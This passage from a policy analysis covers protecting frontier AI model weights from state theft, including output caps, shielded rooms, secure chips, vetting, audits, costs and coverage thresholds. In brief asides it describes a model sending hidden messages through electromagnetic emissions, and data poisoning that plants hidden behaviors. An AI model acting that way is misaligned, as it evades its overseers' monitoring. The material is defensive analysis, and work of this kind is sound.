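| 3.2 kilobytes per second (RAND's example for SL4, 5 percent of the file per year) | 20 years | 5 years |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection and nobody notices. But the model's normal output would need some of the capacity, and a monitoring system could compare the amount of data leaving with the amount researchers had requested. The times also assume one enclave. If a developer kept copies in five enclaves, each capped at 1 megabyte per second, a thief inside all of them could take a different fifth of the file from each and finish in under five days.

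The draft sets no number for the cap and requires each developer to choose one that makes theft "infeasible within acceptable time scales", given the size of the model and the expected attacker. The June text of the control, *Prevent Exfiltration*, still has no figure. A law with this wording would let one company choose a time scale of 23 days and another choose 20 years.

A strict cap on outgoing data is hard to combine with heavy use of the model. If a developer ran 10,000 copies of an automated researcher, each writing 50 tokens a second at about four bytes per token, together they would produce 2 megabytes a second. In less than 12 days, their output would match the size of the model. A cap loose enough to let all of this out would give very little protection.

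The developer could keep most of the output inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves, combining results, or sending out only a general plan for less capable models to carry out. If only one byte in a hundred left, the 10,000 researchers would need 20 kilobytes a second, and copying out the full weights at that rate would take more than three years. The cap therefore looks workable if people can accept summaries of the models' work, but that work would be harder to check from outside the enclave.

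RAND's experts had a heated debate about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. They could both be right about different companies, because the arithmetic depends on how much output each one needs to release.

The cap does not protect algorithmic insights, which are often small enough to transmit in a fraction of a second. It also can't stop someone from carrying out a 2-terabyte storage drive in a pocket. The draft relies on guarded rooms and vetted staff to prevent that.

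### Training across several sites

The cap that slows a thief also obstructs a developer training one model at several sites. In a common form of distributed training, each site holds a copy of the model and works on different data. After each step, the sites exchange their proposed adjustments, one for every parameter, and average them. For the trillion-parameter model, a full set of adjustments at two bytes each is as large as the model, so one exchange at 1 megabyte per second would take 23 days, and a training run needs many thousands of exchanges.

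Since larger transfers have to go on encrypted storage drives, Thiergart and colleagues speculate that a developer might do reinforcement learning with a single exchange of drives per day. They accept that training across sites may otherwise be infeasible. Engineers could compress the adjustments or exchange them less often, but even one exchange a day would have to shrink from 2 terabytes to about 86 gigabytes to fit through the 1-megabyte-per-second connection. Regular deliveries would also create a new target, since a thief who could decrypt the drives might learn most of what the cap was meant to protect.

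### Rooms, chips and staff

The rooms follow the construction rules for US intelligence facilities. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that muffles sound and blocks radio signals, and the rooms usually have no windows. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 if it is locked away.

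Racks holding covered models get a second layer of shielding, which must weaken emissions by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion in power. This makes eavesdropping harder and protects against an advanced model that could send hidden messages by varying its computer's emissions. Governments have built shielded rooms like these for decades, but a frontier data center would be much larger and need far more power and cooling. Thiergart and colleagues think it may need updated rules.

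The chips are further from ready. Under the draft, weights and other sensitive data reach the AI chip encrypted. The chip blocks the server from accessing its memory, decrypts the data, does the computation and encrypts the result before giving the server access again. It also encrypts everything it sends to other chips. An attacker who controls the server should therefore never see the weights.

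Each chip also uses a secret key installed at the factory to sign a record of the software it started with. Another computer can check that record and refuse to send weights to a chip with altered software. Physical protections detect tampering and may erase sensitive data in response. Current chips have only parts of this design.

RAND proposed a more radical solution, a tamperproof device now called a secure weight module. It would do all the computing inside and allow only a few fixed operations. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they expect the complete module to be several years from production.

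The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at the lowest to custody of the weights at the highest. Everyone fills out a background form modeled on the government's, and the company interviews candidates for the top two levels and their references. It rescreens staff at the lowest level every 18 months and those at the highest every 13. People at the third level must report foreign contacts, those at the fourth must also give notice of travel, and those at the fifth accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

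Two people, at least one of them from the highest level, must approve critical operations on the weights. Two authorized people must also be in the secure rooms at all times. A spy who recruited one employee would need to recruit or deceive another.

The access rules may be hard to apply as written. The draft puts every access point to the sealed network in a secure room, and only people with the highest clearance may enter these rooms without a constant escort. A researcher who used the network every day would need either an escort or the same clearance as the people who guard the weights. If the company gave all its researchers that clearance, many people would hold it. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, though others considered this unnecessary or unworkable.

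### What remains unsolved

Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether private vetting is enough against top-priority operations, and they leave open how closely a company can monitor its staff under California and Illinois privacy laws.

Poisoned data is another weakness. An attacker can publish text, images or code that looks harmless but teaches a model a hidden behavior, and a developer that trains on material from the internet may collect it. The draft requires developers to invest in better detection, but until that investment succeeds, it would be inaccurate for a law to describe a developer as protected against this kind of sabotage.

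Long-distance links may also be insecure, even with two encryption devices in series, if a state has spent years looking for flaws in both. Developers would then have to carry more data between sites on drives, which would further restrict distributed training. *Open Questions*, the June list of unresolved issues, still includes both this problem and the detection of poisoned data.

Finally, nobody knows whether suitable chips will be available in time. Chips take years to design, so this is probably the hardest obstacle to meeting the target of 2028 or 2029.

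These gaps matter more for some purposes than others. Poisoned data is mainly a route to sabotage, and a developer that trains at one site needs few long-distance links. A law aimed only at preventing the theft of finished weights could therefore require much of the design before researchers close every gap. Weak vetting would still be a problem even under such a law, because most of the other controls depend on people who could misuse or disable them.

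### How a regulator could check

Under the draft, the company's chief security officer or a site manager certifies that its rooms meet the standard. Thiergart and colleagues treat self-certification as an open question, asking whether it gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A regulator would want someone else to check, and could combine several methods of checking.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
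|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Whether required controls are present | A company can satisfy the list and still be easy to rob |
| Independent audit | Whether the controls work as the company claims | Few people have the skills, and auditors may depend on the company for business |
| Commercial attack exercise | Whether skilled criminals and some state groups could get in | Cannot reproduce a top-priority state operation |
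| Classified attack exercise | Whether some of a state's own techniques succeed | Shorter and smaller than a real operation |
| Resident inspectors | Whether controls stay in place between other checks | Inspectors can miss hidden flaws or become too close to the company |

A checklist works well for physical facts. An engineer can measure whether a rack weakens emissions by 100 decibels, test whether a chip rejects unsigned code, or try to push data past the cap. But many of the draft's controls let the developer make the important choices, including the size of the cap, which actions need two people's approval, and how often to test whether data can get out. Two companies could meet every requirement and have very different security. Gekker and colleagues warn that companies may optimize for whatever an assessor measures and neglect the rest.

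*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside experts, given deep and secure access to non-public information, evaluate developers against relevant standards and verify their safety and security claims. To check weight security, an auditor might pick a random week, compare every recorded access to the weights with the approvals, and search other machines for forgotten copies. This could reveal careless practices that a review of written policies would miss.

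Auditors need independence as well as access. Gekker and colleagues point to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law that limits the consulting services that financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would be harder to follow at first because few people understand both frontier models and state espionage. Researchers would also have to test whether different auditors reach the same verdict on the same company, and whether companies that score well suffer fewer break-ins.

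Attack exercises test how the defenses work together. According to Gekker and colleagues, commercial teams can imitate criminal groups and some state-sponsored ones but not an OC5 operation, so a test for SL5 would need government agencies. Using a secret technique on a company's network would risk revealing it, so the NSA might hold back some of its best methods, and China may have others that the NSA does not know about.

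Gekker and colleagues suggest compensating for this by giving testers a head start, such as an employee's login details, full knowledge of the system, entry to the building or access that simulates an unknown software flaw. They also want deadlines for repairs, for example two weeks for urgent flaws and four for serious ones, and another test after the repairs.

A regulator could use this method to check for the eight independent layers of defense that RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for. It could let the testers past seven layers to see whether the eighth stopped them, then do the same for each of the others. If the layers were independent and an attacker had a 50 percent chance of getting through each one, the chance of getting through all eight would be about 0.4 percent. But if one administrator could turn off five of them, the company would have far fewer than eight independent layers. An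 audit of who controls each layer might reveal this at lower cost than a test attack.

### Why passing a test does not prove SL5

A failed attack is only weak evidence that a developer has reached SL5. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes this point about one company that offered "advanced security red teaming" (simulated attacks) as a safeguard for its weights. It describes such testing as a way to gather evidence, and gives the company a score of 10 percent for proof that its measures would be sufficient.

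Suppose a government team attacks a developer every quarter for two years and fails all eight times. If each attack had a 31 percent chance of success, eight failures in a row would still happen about 5 percent of the time, so a success rate that high could not be ruled out by the usual statistical standard. Ruling out a rate of 10 percent would take 29 failed attacks in a row, or more than seven years of quarterly exercises. By then the developer would have replaced most of its chips and software, so the early results would apply to a different system.

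Those figures apply only to attackers like the testers. Twenty people working for three months put in five person-years of labor, while an OC5 operation with 1,000 people working for two years puts in 2,000, or 400 times as much. The larger operation could also start by corrupting a supplier long before the equipment arrived. A successful defense against the testers gives some reason for confidence, especially if they had a generous head start, but it does not show what the larger team would achieve.

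Mathematical proofs could help secure narrow parts of the system. Gekker and colleagues propose formally verifying that a network node, program or AI agent cannot send out more than a set amount of data, and think AI coding tools could make such proofs practical. A proof covers every possible input, which testing cannot do. But it holds only if the hardware matches the design, and it cannot show that employees will refuse bribes.

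RAND's definition of SL5 requires a plausible claim rather than proof. A regulator could ask the developer to make that claim in a written argument that identifies each route to the weights, explains what blocks it, and supports the explanation with measurements, audits and test results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that developers make such a case in advance. Independent experts could then look for flaws in the argument as well as try to break into the network. They would still have to use judgment, and two competent panels might disagree.

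On-site inspectors could keep the evidence about a developer's security current. Gekker and colleagues suggest as a model the American nuclear regulator's program, which places at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site. An inspector at an AI developer might notice lapses that annual auditors could easily miss, such as staff propping open a secure door or temporarily raising the bandwidth cap to meet a deadline.

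### Whether delay is enough

A few of the security experts RAND interviewed claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, while some thought the SL3 benchmark would be sufficient against every attacker. Because experts disagree this much, a legislature cannot treat either SL4 or SL5 as a settled way to stop state attackers.

Skeptics have good reasons to doubt that state-level security can be built and verified. A spy needs only one route that works, so a developer must defend every supplier, employee and piece of software. The weights must also be usable, and each connection that allows their use is a possible way in for an attacker. Companies under pressure to ship products may install a weaker version of a demanding control under the same name, such as a "sealed" network with several exceptions for convenience.

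In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said developers could at least make attacks "a lot more expensive", though she does not promise perfect protection. The case for state-level security can rest on that claim. Even a leading state can mount few OC5 operations, so if a developer stopped everything weaker, the state would have to give up another high-priority target to steal from that developer. An operation that needs more people and time also gives defenders more chances to detect it.

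Delaying theft can be worth as much as preventing it when the purpose is to preserve a lead. Chinese developers trail by only about seven months, so if a thief needed a year to copy each new model, the stolen copy would usually be no better than what those developers had built by then. The model's original developer would have protected most of its competitive value without making theft impossible.

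Raising the cost is less convincing by itself. Even the $1 billion that RAND assumes for the largest operations is about a tenth of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so a rich state might willingly pay it. Delay also does less to contain a dangerous model. A copy that can help someone build a biological weapon remains dangerous a year later, although the extra time would let governments prepare vaccines and other defenses.

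A legislature that accepted the argument for delay could write a requirement that is easier to verify than SL5, such as requiring that an attacker in full control of an enclave's computers would need at least two years to send out a usable copy of the weights. An inspector could check this from the size of the smallest usable copy and the capacity of the physical connections. For the trillion-parameter model rounded to half a byte per number, the connections could carry no more than about 8 kilobytes per second in total. A developer would know before an attack whether it met this requirement, but the law would need separate rules for drives, staff and algorithmic insights.

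## What the requirement would cost in money and speed

No reliable public estimate exists of what SL4 or SL5 would cost a frontier developer. The only price for SL5 seems to be Nevo's "tens of billions" of dollars for full-scale, government-owned sites, and Nevo gives no breakdown. The loss of speed could matter more than the money, and the best-known figure for it is a hypothetical 10 percent that Aschenbrenner used in an argument.

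### Published figures

Nevo does not say how many sites the money would buy, or how much of it would go to buildings, power and chips that a developer would need anyway. An ordinary frontier data center can also cost tens of billions of dollars, so security could account for a small part of his figure or most of it. Epoch AI has broken down the cost of ordinary AI data centers into items such as land, labor and maintenance. Engineers could estimate the extra cost of security by adding shielding, guards and secure chips to that baseline. No comparable public figure seems to exist for SL4, or for converting an existing data center to either level.

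A developer's total security budget would be a poor measure of what SL5 would cost. It also pays for protecting customer data and office systems, and it would leave out much of the cost of SL5, such as more expensive buildings, idle chips and slower research. Security staff would probably be a small part of the total. If each member of the 100-person team in RAND's SL4 benchmark cost $500,000 a year, the team would cost $50 million a year. Leaving 1 percent of its computing idle would cost Anthropic nearly $400 million a year at its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026.

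Construction delays are also expensive. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins et al.) estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. The estimate concerns slow permits and grid connections, but an equally long wait for radio shielding would cost just as much. If the loss grows in proportion to size and time, a three-month delay to a one-gigawatt site would cost more than $1.25 billion. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the outset, so a rule would cost less if Congress announced it before companies designed their next sites.

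Even Nevo's figure is small compared with the industry's total investment. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* cites projections that capital spending by the largest cloud companies will pass $1 trillion by 2027. A $30 billion program would be about 3 percent of that. It would be a much heavier burden for a single developer, equal to about nine months of Anthropic's recent spending on computing.

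The evidence on lost speed is mostly qualitative. For *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven existing security regimes, including those for nuclear plants and chemical facilities, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They concluded that binding government standards would provide the most security and place the heaviest burden on industry, but did not quantify either. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly accepted that the strictest protections were costly but disputed whether they were worth it.

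In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) estimates that raising the protection of weights from SL3 to SL5 would take about 12 months, even as a top government priority. He based the estimate partly on polls of security professionals. A developer could keep working while it installed the protections, so the estimate doesn't measure how much research would be lost.

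### Where the time goes

Much of the delay would come from small interruptions to daily work. The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues requires any code that touches the weights directly to be tested and signed before it runs. If each approval took half a day, a researcher who adjusts an experiment ten times a day could do so only twice. The draft allows looser rules elsewhere on the sealed network, which should spare many experiments that only query the model. People who retrain the model or study its internal workings, including safety researchers, would lose the most time.

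Outside material would also arrive more slowly, because software would have to screen each new dataset and people would have to review the items it flagged. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' benchmark for protecting the methods behind a model against standard state operations also rules out AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. A frontier developer could avoid most of that loss by running its own assistant inside the network.

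Restricting access to fewer people could slow research more. Dean assumed that around 1,000 employees at a leading American developer worked with model weights in their daily research in late 2024. In his forecast, the number with broad access to the latest research secrets falls from about 2,000 to about 100 by the end of 2027, but by then AI does much of the research. A company that made the same cut before it could automate the work would slow its research far more. Strict compartments are a particular problem in AI because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, and separate teams might unknowingly solve the same problem twice.

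At the highest level of protection for algorithmic insights, the restrictions apply even when systems are down. An engineer who would normally fix a fault from home would have to travel to a secure site while expensive chips sat idle.

The limits on moving data between sites could also slow the largest training runs. If a developer had to train on one site with half the chips it would otherwise have used, the run would take roughly twice as long. The developer could wait for a larger site instead, but that would also take time.

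### Research models and models for sale

The expense and delay depend heavily on whether the rule covers models that only employees use or models sold to the public. Commercial models usually have to be available online, as RAND noted in 2024, and customers cannot reach a sealed network. Requiring SL5 for an unreleased research model would mainly slow research and add construction costs. If the requirement extended to commercial models, the developer could also lose much of its revenue.

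RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a partial solution, a purpose-built SL5 site that only runs finished models. The design relies on strict separation between parts of the system, one-way data links, and mathematical proofs for critical components. RAND says developers could build such sites today with proven technology. This is much more optimistic than its 2024 judgment that SL5 was impossible, but securing a site that only runs finished models is easier than securing training and research.

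Such a site would suit few ordinary customers. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connectivity and fixed software restrict what it can do. It would probably frustrate a business that wanted a model to search the web or work with its online files.

Congress could therefore require SL5 until a model's release and a lower level afterward. Aschenbrenner rejects this kind of compromise in *Situational Awareness*, where he wants data centers that serve models to be as secure as those that train them. The compromise would preserve a developer's head start while the developer used the model internally. It would do much less to contain a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because a thief could wait for the release, when security would drop.

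### Whether delay would hand China the lead

The requirement would certainly delay American developers, and the United States could lose part of its lead to prevent a theft that would never have happened. Mitch and colleagues note that Chinese developers might not face equally strict rules. They may also be able to catch up without stealing anything. Harris and Harris, who favor much stronger security, call them "genuine contenders, even absent espionage" and say China has announced infrastructure investments worth about a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for purchasing power.

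Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American developers and policymakers share the fear that a slowdown by the United States alone would cede the frontier to China. Some advocates of light regulation would rather rely on faster innovation and export controls, a position that War on the Rocks (2025) describes but argues against.

An example with assumed numbers shows when the objection holds. Suppose an American developer leads by nine months, the top of the six-to-nine-month range that former White House AI adviser David Sacks gave in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Suppose security measures slow the developer by two months, which cuts its lead to seven, but also lower the chance of theft to 10 percent. If a theft would erase the whole lead, the expected lead is 90 percent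 of seven months, or 6.3 months.

Without the security, the developer keeps its nine-month lead unless someone steals the model. If the chance of theft is 30 percent, the expected lead is 70 percent of nine months, which is also 6.3 months. The requirement therefore increases the expected lead only if the chance of theft without it exceeds 30 percent. If the delay is one month, the expected lead with security rises to 7.2 months and the threshold falls to 20 percent. With a four-month delay, the expected lead is 4.5 months and the threshold is 50 percent.

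The table also gives the threshold for other leads. The 18-month row uses the midpoint of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might secure by acting against distillation and export-control evasion.

| Lead without security | Threshold if security costs 1 month | 2 months | 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% | 40% | 70% |
| 9 months | 20% | 30% | 50% |
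| 18 months | 15% | 20% | 30% |

The objection is strongest when the lead is short and the security measures cause long delays. A developer with a six-month lead should accept a four-month delay only if theft is very likely. With a one-month delay, even a moderate risk of theft justifies the requirement. The security professionals in Dean's polls largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. But the case for accepting a delay depends on the chance of a theft that erases the lead, which is lower than the chance of any theft.

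The calculation treats the delay as a single loss, although strict security would slow research for as long as it stayed in place. A 10 percent slowdown would delay research by two months over the first 20 months, and the delay would keep growing. If Chinese developers advanced at the pace American ones had kept before the rule, a nine-month American lead would disappear after seven and a half years, or after two and a half years with a 30 percent slowdown.

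A developer might also lose only part of its lead after a theft, since the thief would still need enough computing power to use the model. If the developer lost half its lead, the threshold in the nine-month example with a two-month delay would rise from 30 percent to about 52 percent.

Other omitted factors favor security. The calculation counts every month equally, but Aschenbrenner thinks a very short lead would leave no room to make advanced AI safe. Suppose developers need at least six months for safety work. If security delays them by two months, they have seven months left and a 90 percent chance of having enough time, so security is worthwhile if the chance of theft would otherwise exceed 10 percent. If it delays them by four months, they never have enough time, even if nobody steals the model. The calculation also leaves out sabotage and the harm that criminals or terrorists could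 do with a stolen copy.

The size of the lead is uncertain. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had told senior officials it was four to six months ahead of its competition, but that DeepSeek's rapid progress then called this estimate into question. Chan testified to the House committee on China that the gap was "several months or more".

Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that American companies are racing to build the most capable systems, while China is trying to reach as many users as possible with free models that are good enough for many purposes. A lead in capability may therefore not be China's main goal, and a two-month delay to the best American model might make little difference to the competition for users.

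People also disagree about whether slower progress would be a drawback. Axios quotes Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who wrote that "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." The Institute for Progress (IFP) warns that governments should not decide lightly to slow AI.

Finally, the calculation treats the United States as a single developer. The AI Futures Project puts the top American companies zero to two months apart. A company that alone accepted a two-month delay could fall behind an American rival even if the country's lead over China barely changed.

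### Who pays

If developers pay, they have reason to find cheaper ways to meet the standard, but also to avoid triggering it. The government already imposes large costs on private companies for national security. Aschenbrenner estimated that export controls on advanced chips cost American investors hundreds of billions of dollars.

Developers could pass the cost on to customers. Creative Strategies' *Confidential AI* reports that customers in regulated industries have paid roughly 20 to 30 percent more for computing with hardware isolation. The analyst firm calls this a working estimate, and it is a poor guide to what customers would pay for SL5, which requires much more than isolated chips. Those customers were paying to protect their own data, and they would gain much less from protecting the developer's weights. Higher American prices could also push some of them toward the free Chinese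 models that Lohn describes.

Taxpayers have a reason to contribute, because the public would bear much of the harm from a theft. But if the government covered the full cost of security, developers would have little reason to economize and might bill the government for buildings they had planned anyway. A fixed payment for each megawatt of secure capacity would avoid part of this problem, because a company that met the standard for less could keep the difference. Neither subsidy would compensate a developer for falling months behind a competitor.

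The government would also have to pay for enforcement. IFP says CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards center, has an operating budget of $15 million, and estimates that the center needs at least $84 million a year for the AI-readiness work already assigned to it. Security inspections would add to that, but they would still cost very little compared with a secure site.

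## Which developers and models to cover, and whether incumbents gain

A security team costs roughly the same at a small developer as at a large one. An SL4 team costing $50 million a year would equal about 0.1 percent of what Anthropic now spends on computing, but a sixth of a developer's $300 million annual budget. Critics of AI regulation therefore expect a mandate to withstand state attackers to protect today's largest developers from competition.

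Some critics think the purpose of these proposals is to help incumbents. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of seeking "regulatory capture", in which companies bend regulation to their own advantage. He was responding to Amodei's November 2026 plan for federal legislation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks objected to "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and wrote that the plan "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models" in use at businesses.

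*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The plan is not a security mandate, but its risk assessments cover security. A passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) would require companies to assess security risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, but the passage doesn't set a level of protection.

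Sacks's point about fixed costs applies even more strongly to a security mandate, because shielded rooms and guards cost more than reports. His point about small custom models is weaker here, because the duties Amodei proposes would apply to "frontier" models and companies. A bank that adapts a small model to read its own documents would be exempt unless Congress defined "frontier" too broadly.

### Evidence about motives

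Some people who want regulation also distrust the large developers. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that Anthropic's advocacy has led to accusations of regulatory capture.

Anthropic's proposals don't fit the accusation very well. In 2025 it proposed transparency rules for developers with about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Its June 2026 framework raised the revenue figure to $500 million, which would exempt more of its smaller rivals. CSIS compared nine frontier AI governance frameworks and found that Anthropic's 2025 proposal was the only one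 without security measures. In the newer framework, Anthropic (2026) asks for a security program "robust to external and insider threats" but doesn't specify a RAND level.

Other critics accuse the company of wanting too little regulation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and served the company's business interests. Anthropic could be acting from self-interest in both cases. But if it wanted to use security costs to price out its rivals, it would probably lobby for an expensive statutory standard. It has recommended SL4 for the industry without asking Congress to require it.

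Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. This would spare small companies the cost of compliance, but product liability does not cover the theft of a model from storage.

### Evidence from security certification

The government already requires security certification in other markets, but there is little public evidence on how many companies this has kept out. The closest comparison is FedRAMP, which has certified cloud services for federal agencies since 2011. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2024 that estimates of the cost of an authorization ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. Some small vendors avoid much of this cost by running their software on a platform another company has already had certified, such as Palantir's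 FedStart.

CMMC, the Pentagon's certification for contractors, shows the fixed-cost problem more clearly. The Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment at the middle level would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000, only about an eighth more. Neither figure includes the cost of the security measures themselves. In 2022, before CMMC took effect, the Pentagon reported that the number of small businesses in the defense industry had fallen by more than 40 percent in a decade.

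Better evidence on market entry comes from privacy law. Economists led by Rebecca Janssen estimated that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation cut the number of new apps entering Google's store by about half. Most app makers are tiny compared with frontier developers, so the estimate is a poor guide to how many AI companies a mandate would deter. But it does suggest that laws imposing similar duties on companies of nearly every size may discourage new entrants.

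### Where proposals draw the line

To answer the objection that regulation would benefit incumbents, its supporters usually propose exempting smaller developers. CSIS compares the thresholds in state and European law. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes two revenue tiers in the House draft of June 2026. ARI also proposed thresholds for its pre-release reviews, which index.vn reports.

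| Text | Coverage |
|---|---|
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act (as amended), Massachusetts S. 2630 | Models above 10^26 operations, if the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models above 10^26 operations that cost at least $100 million; modified models that took at least 10^25 more and cost at least $10 million |
| EU AI Act, strictest duties | Models above 10^25 operations, and smaller ones that the AI Office designates |
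| Michigan H.B. 4668 | Developers that spent over $5 million on computing for a model and over $100 million on models in the past year |
| House draft, June 2026 | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million; a separate tier above $500 million |
| ARI, 2026 | Companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million from AI |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Developers of models above 10^25 operations that also earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
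| Warner's bill | Models with dangerous capabilities, whatever their size |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Models that officials designate after classified tests, if the developer takes part |

Training compute has a large advantage as a threshold for security rules, because a developer can calculate it before a run begins and so knows years ahead whether it will need a secure building. But compute is a poor measure of danger. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given result every eight months, one that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 27 months. Distillation can reduce the amount further. An early version of New York's bill had a separate threshold for distilled models, but legislators later removed it. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

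Outsiders also can't easily measure compute. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About 15 more fell between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concludes that California's test would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That list is probably too short, because leading developers often don't publish their compute and Epoch AI has to estimate it. A regulator would need the power to demand the figures.

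Revenue is much easier to audit, but it doesn't measure what a spy could steal from a company. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by a former OpenAI chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. California and the House draft also use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company could have a frontier model for a year or more before it crossed the revenue threshold.

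A test based on spending would cover such a company. It needs rules about what counts as spending, because a cloud provider may supply computing in return for shares, or a government may supply it free. Valuing that computing at its market price would solve this problem. The test would still miss a developer that reaches the frontier cheaply.

### Tests of capability and power to designate

Measured capability is the criterion for coverage that tracks the danger most closely. U.S. Senator Mark Warner's bill covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks posing serious national-security, economic or public-health risks. The bill's Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would develop the tests. The words "could be modified" sensibly cover a dangerous model whose safeguards a thief could remove, but they might also cover a weak model that someone could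 improve with much more training.

The board would include experts from AI developers as well as officials and outsiders. Members could not vote on decisions that would directly and materially benefit their employers. That rule would stop an OpenAI employee from voting on whether to exempt an OpenAI model, but perhaps not from helping to design a general test that suited the company. Under Warner's bill, a provider could contest whether its model belonged on the registry, which would protect a small company from a mistaken classification.

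The June 2026 executive order uses classified benchmarks. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) would develop the benchmarking process. Secrecy makes it harder for companies to train their models to pass, but it also makes it harder for a small developer to know how close it is to the threshold. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that the NSA benchmarks test cyber capabilities. A model that was dangerous only in biology could therefore fall outside them.

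A capability test also comes too late to be the only trigger, because nobody can fully measure a model's capabilities until it has been trained.

Officials can correct a numerical threshold by designating particular models. The EU's AI Office can do this for models below 10^25 operations. An abandoned provision in SB 53 would have let California's attorney general recommend covering smaller developers, but only the legislature could have added them. The EU's method is faster, but California's would have made it harder for one official to single out a disfavored company. Letting developers designate their own models, as the SL5 Task Force's draft does, is the weakest method and is reasonable only in a voluntary standard.

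### Four invented developers

The tests give very different results for four invented developers. Suppose each has a model that is dangerously good at breaking into computer systems.

| | Giant | Startup | Efficient lab | Open publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, in operations | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Annual revenue, all from AI | $30 billion | $40 million | $150 million | $800 million |
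| Annual research and development | $20 billion | $2 billion | $300 million | $900 million |
| Computing for training, per year | $10 billion | $1.2 billion | $70 million | $300 million |
| Model | Sold online | Used only internally | Sold online | Weights published |

Here is whom each test would cover:

| Test | Giant | Startup | Efficient lab | Open publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | Yes | No | No | Yes |
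| EU: 10^25 operations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ARI: $100 million on training compute or $500 million AI revenue | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic: 10^25 operations, plus AI revenue or research spending | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Warner's definition of a frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Executive order | If it takes part | If it takes part | If it takes part | If it takes part |

California's test does not cover the startup, which also falls below the House draft's lower revenue tier. Yet the startup is an excellent target for spies because it has a frontier model, valuable research and probably a small security staff. A $50 million security team would take 2.5 percent of its research budget, so a revenue exemption meant to protect newcomers would spare this one a cost it could afford.

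The efficient lab is the harder case. The same team would take about 17 percent of its research budget, so Sacks's objection is strong here, and the lab would be exempt under all three American numerical tests. But its model is dangerous, and exempting the lab would leave that model fairly easy for a state to steal. Covering the lab without helping it pay might drive it out of the market.

Every mandatory test covers the open publisher, although guarding weights that anyone can download would achieve nothing.

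### Regulating the company

Legislators could also regulate particular companies instead of particular models. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that training compute is an increasingly poor guide to a model's risk, and that some risks arise from a developer's activities as a whole. They suggested a company-level trigger, such as very high spending on AI research and development.

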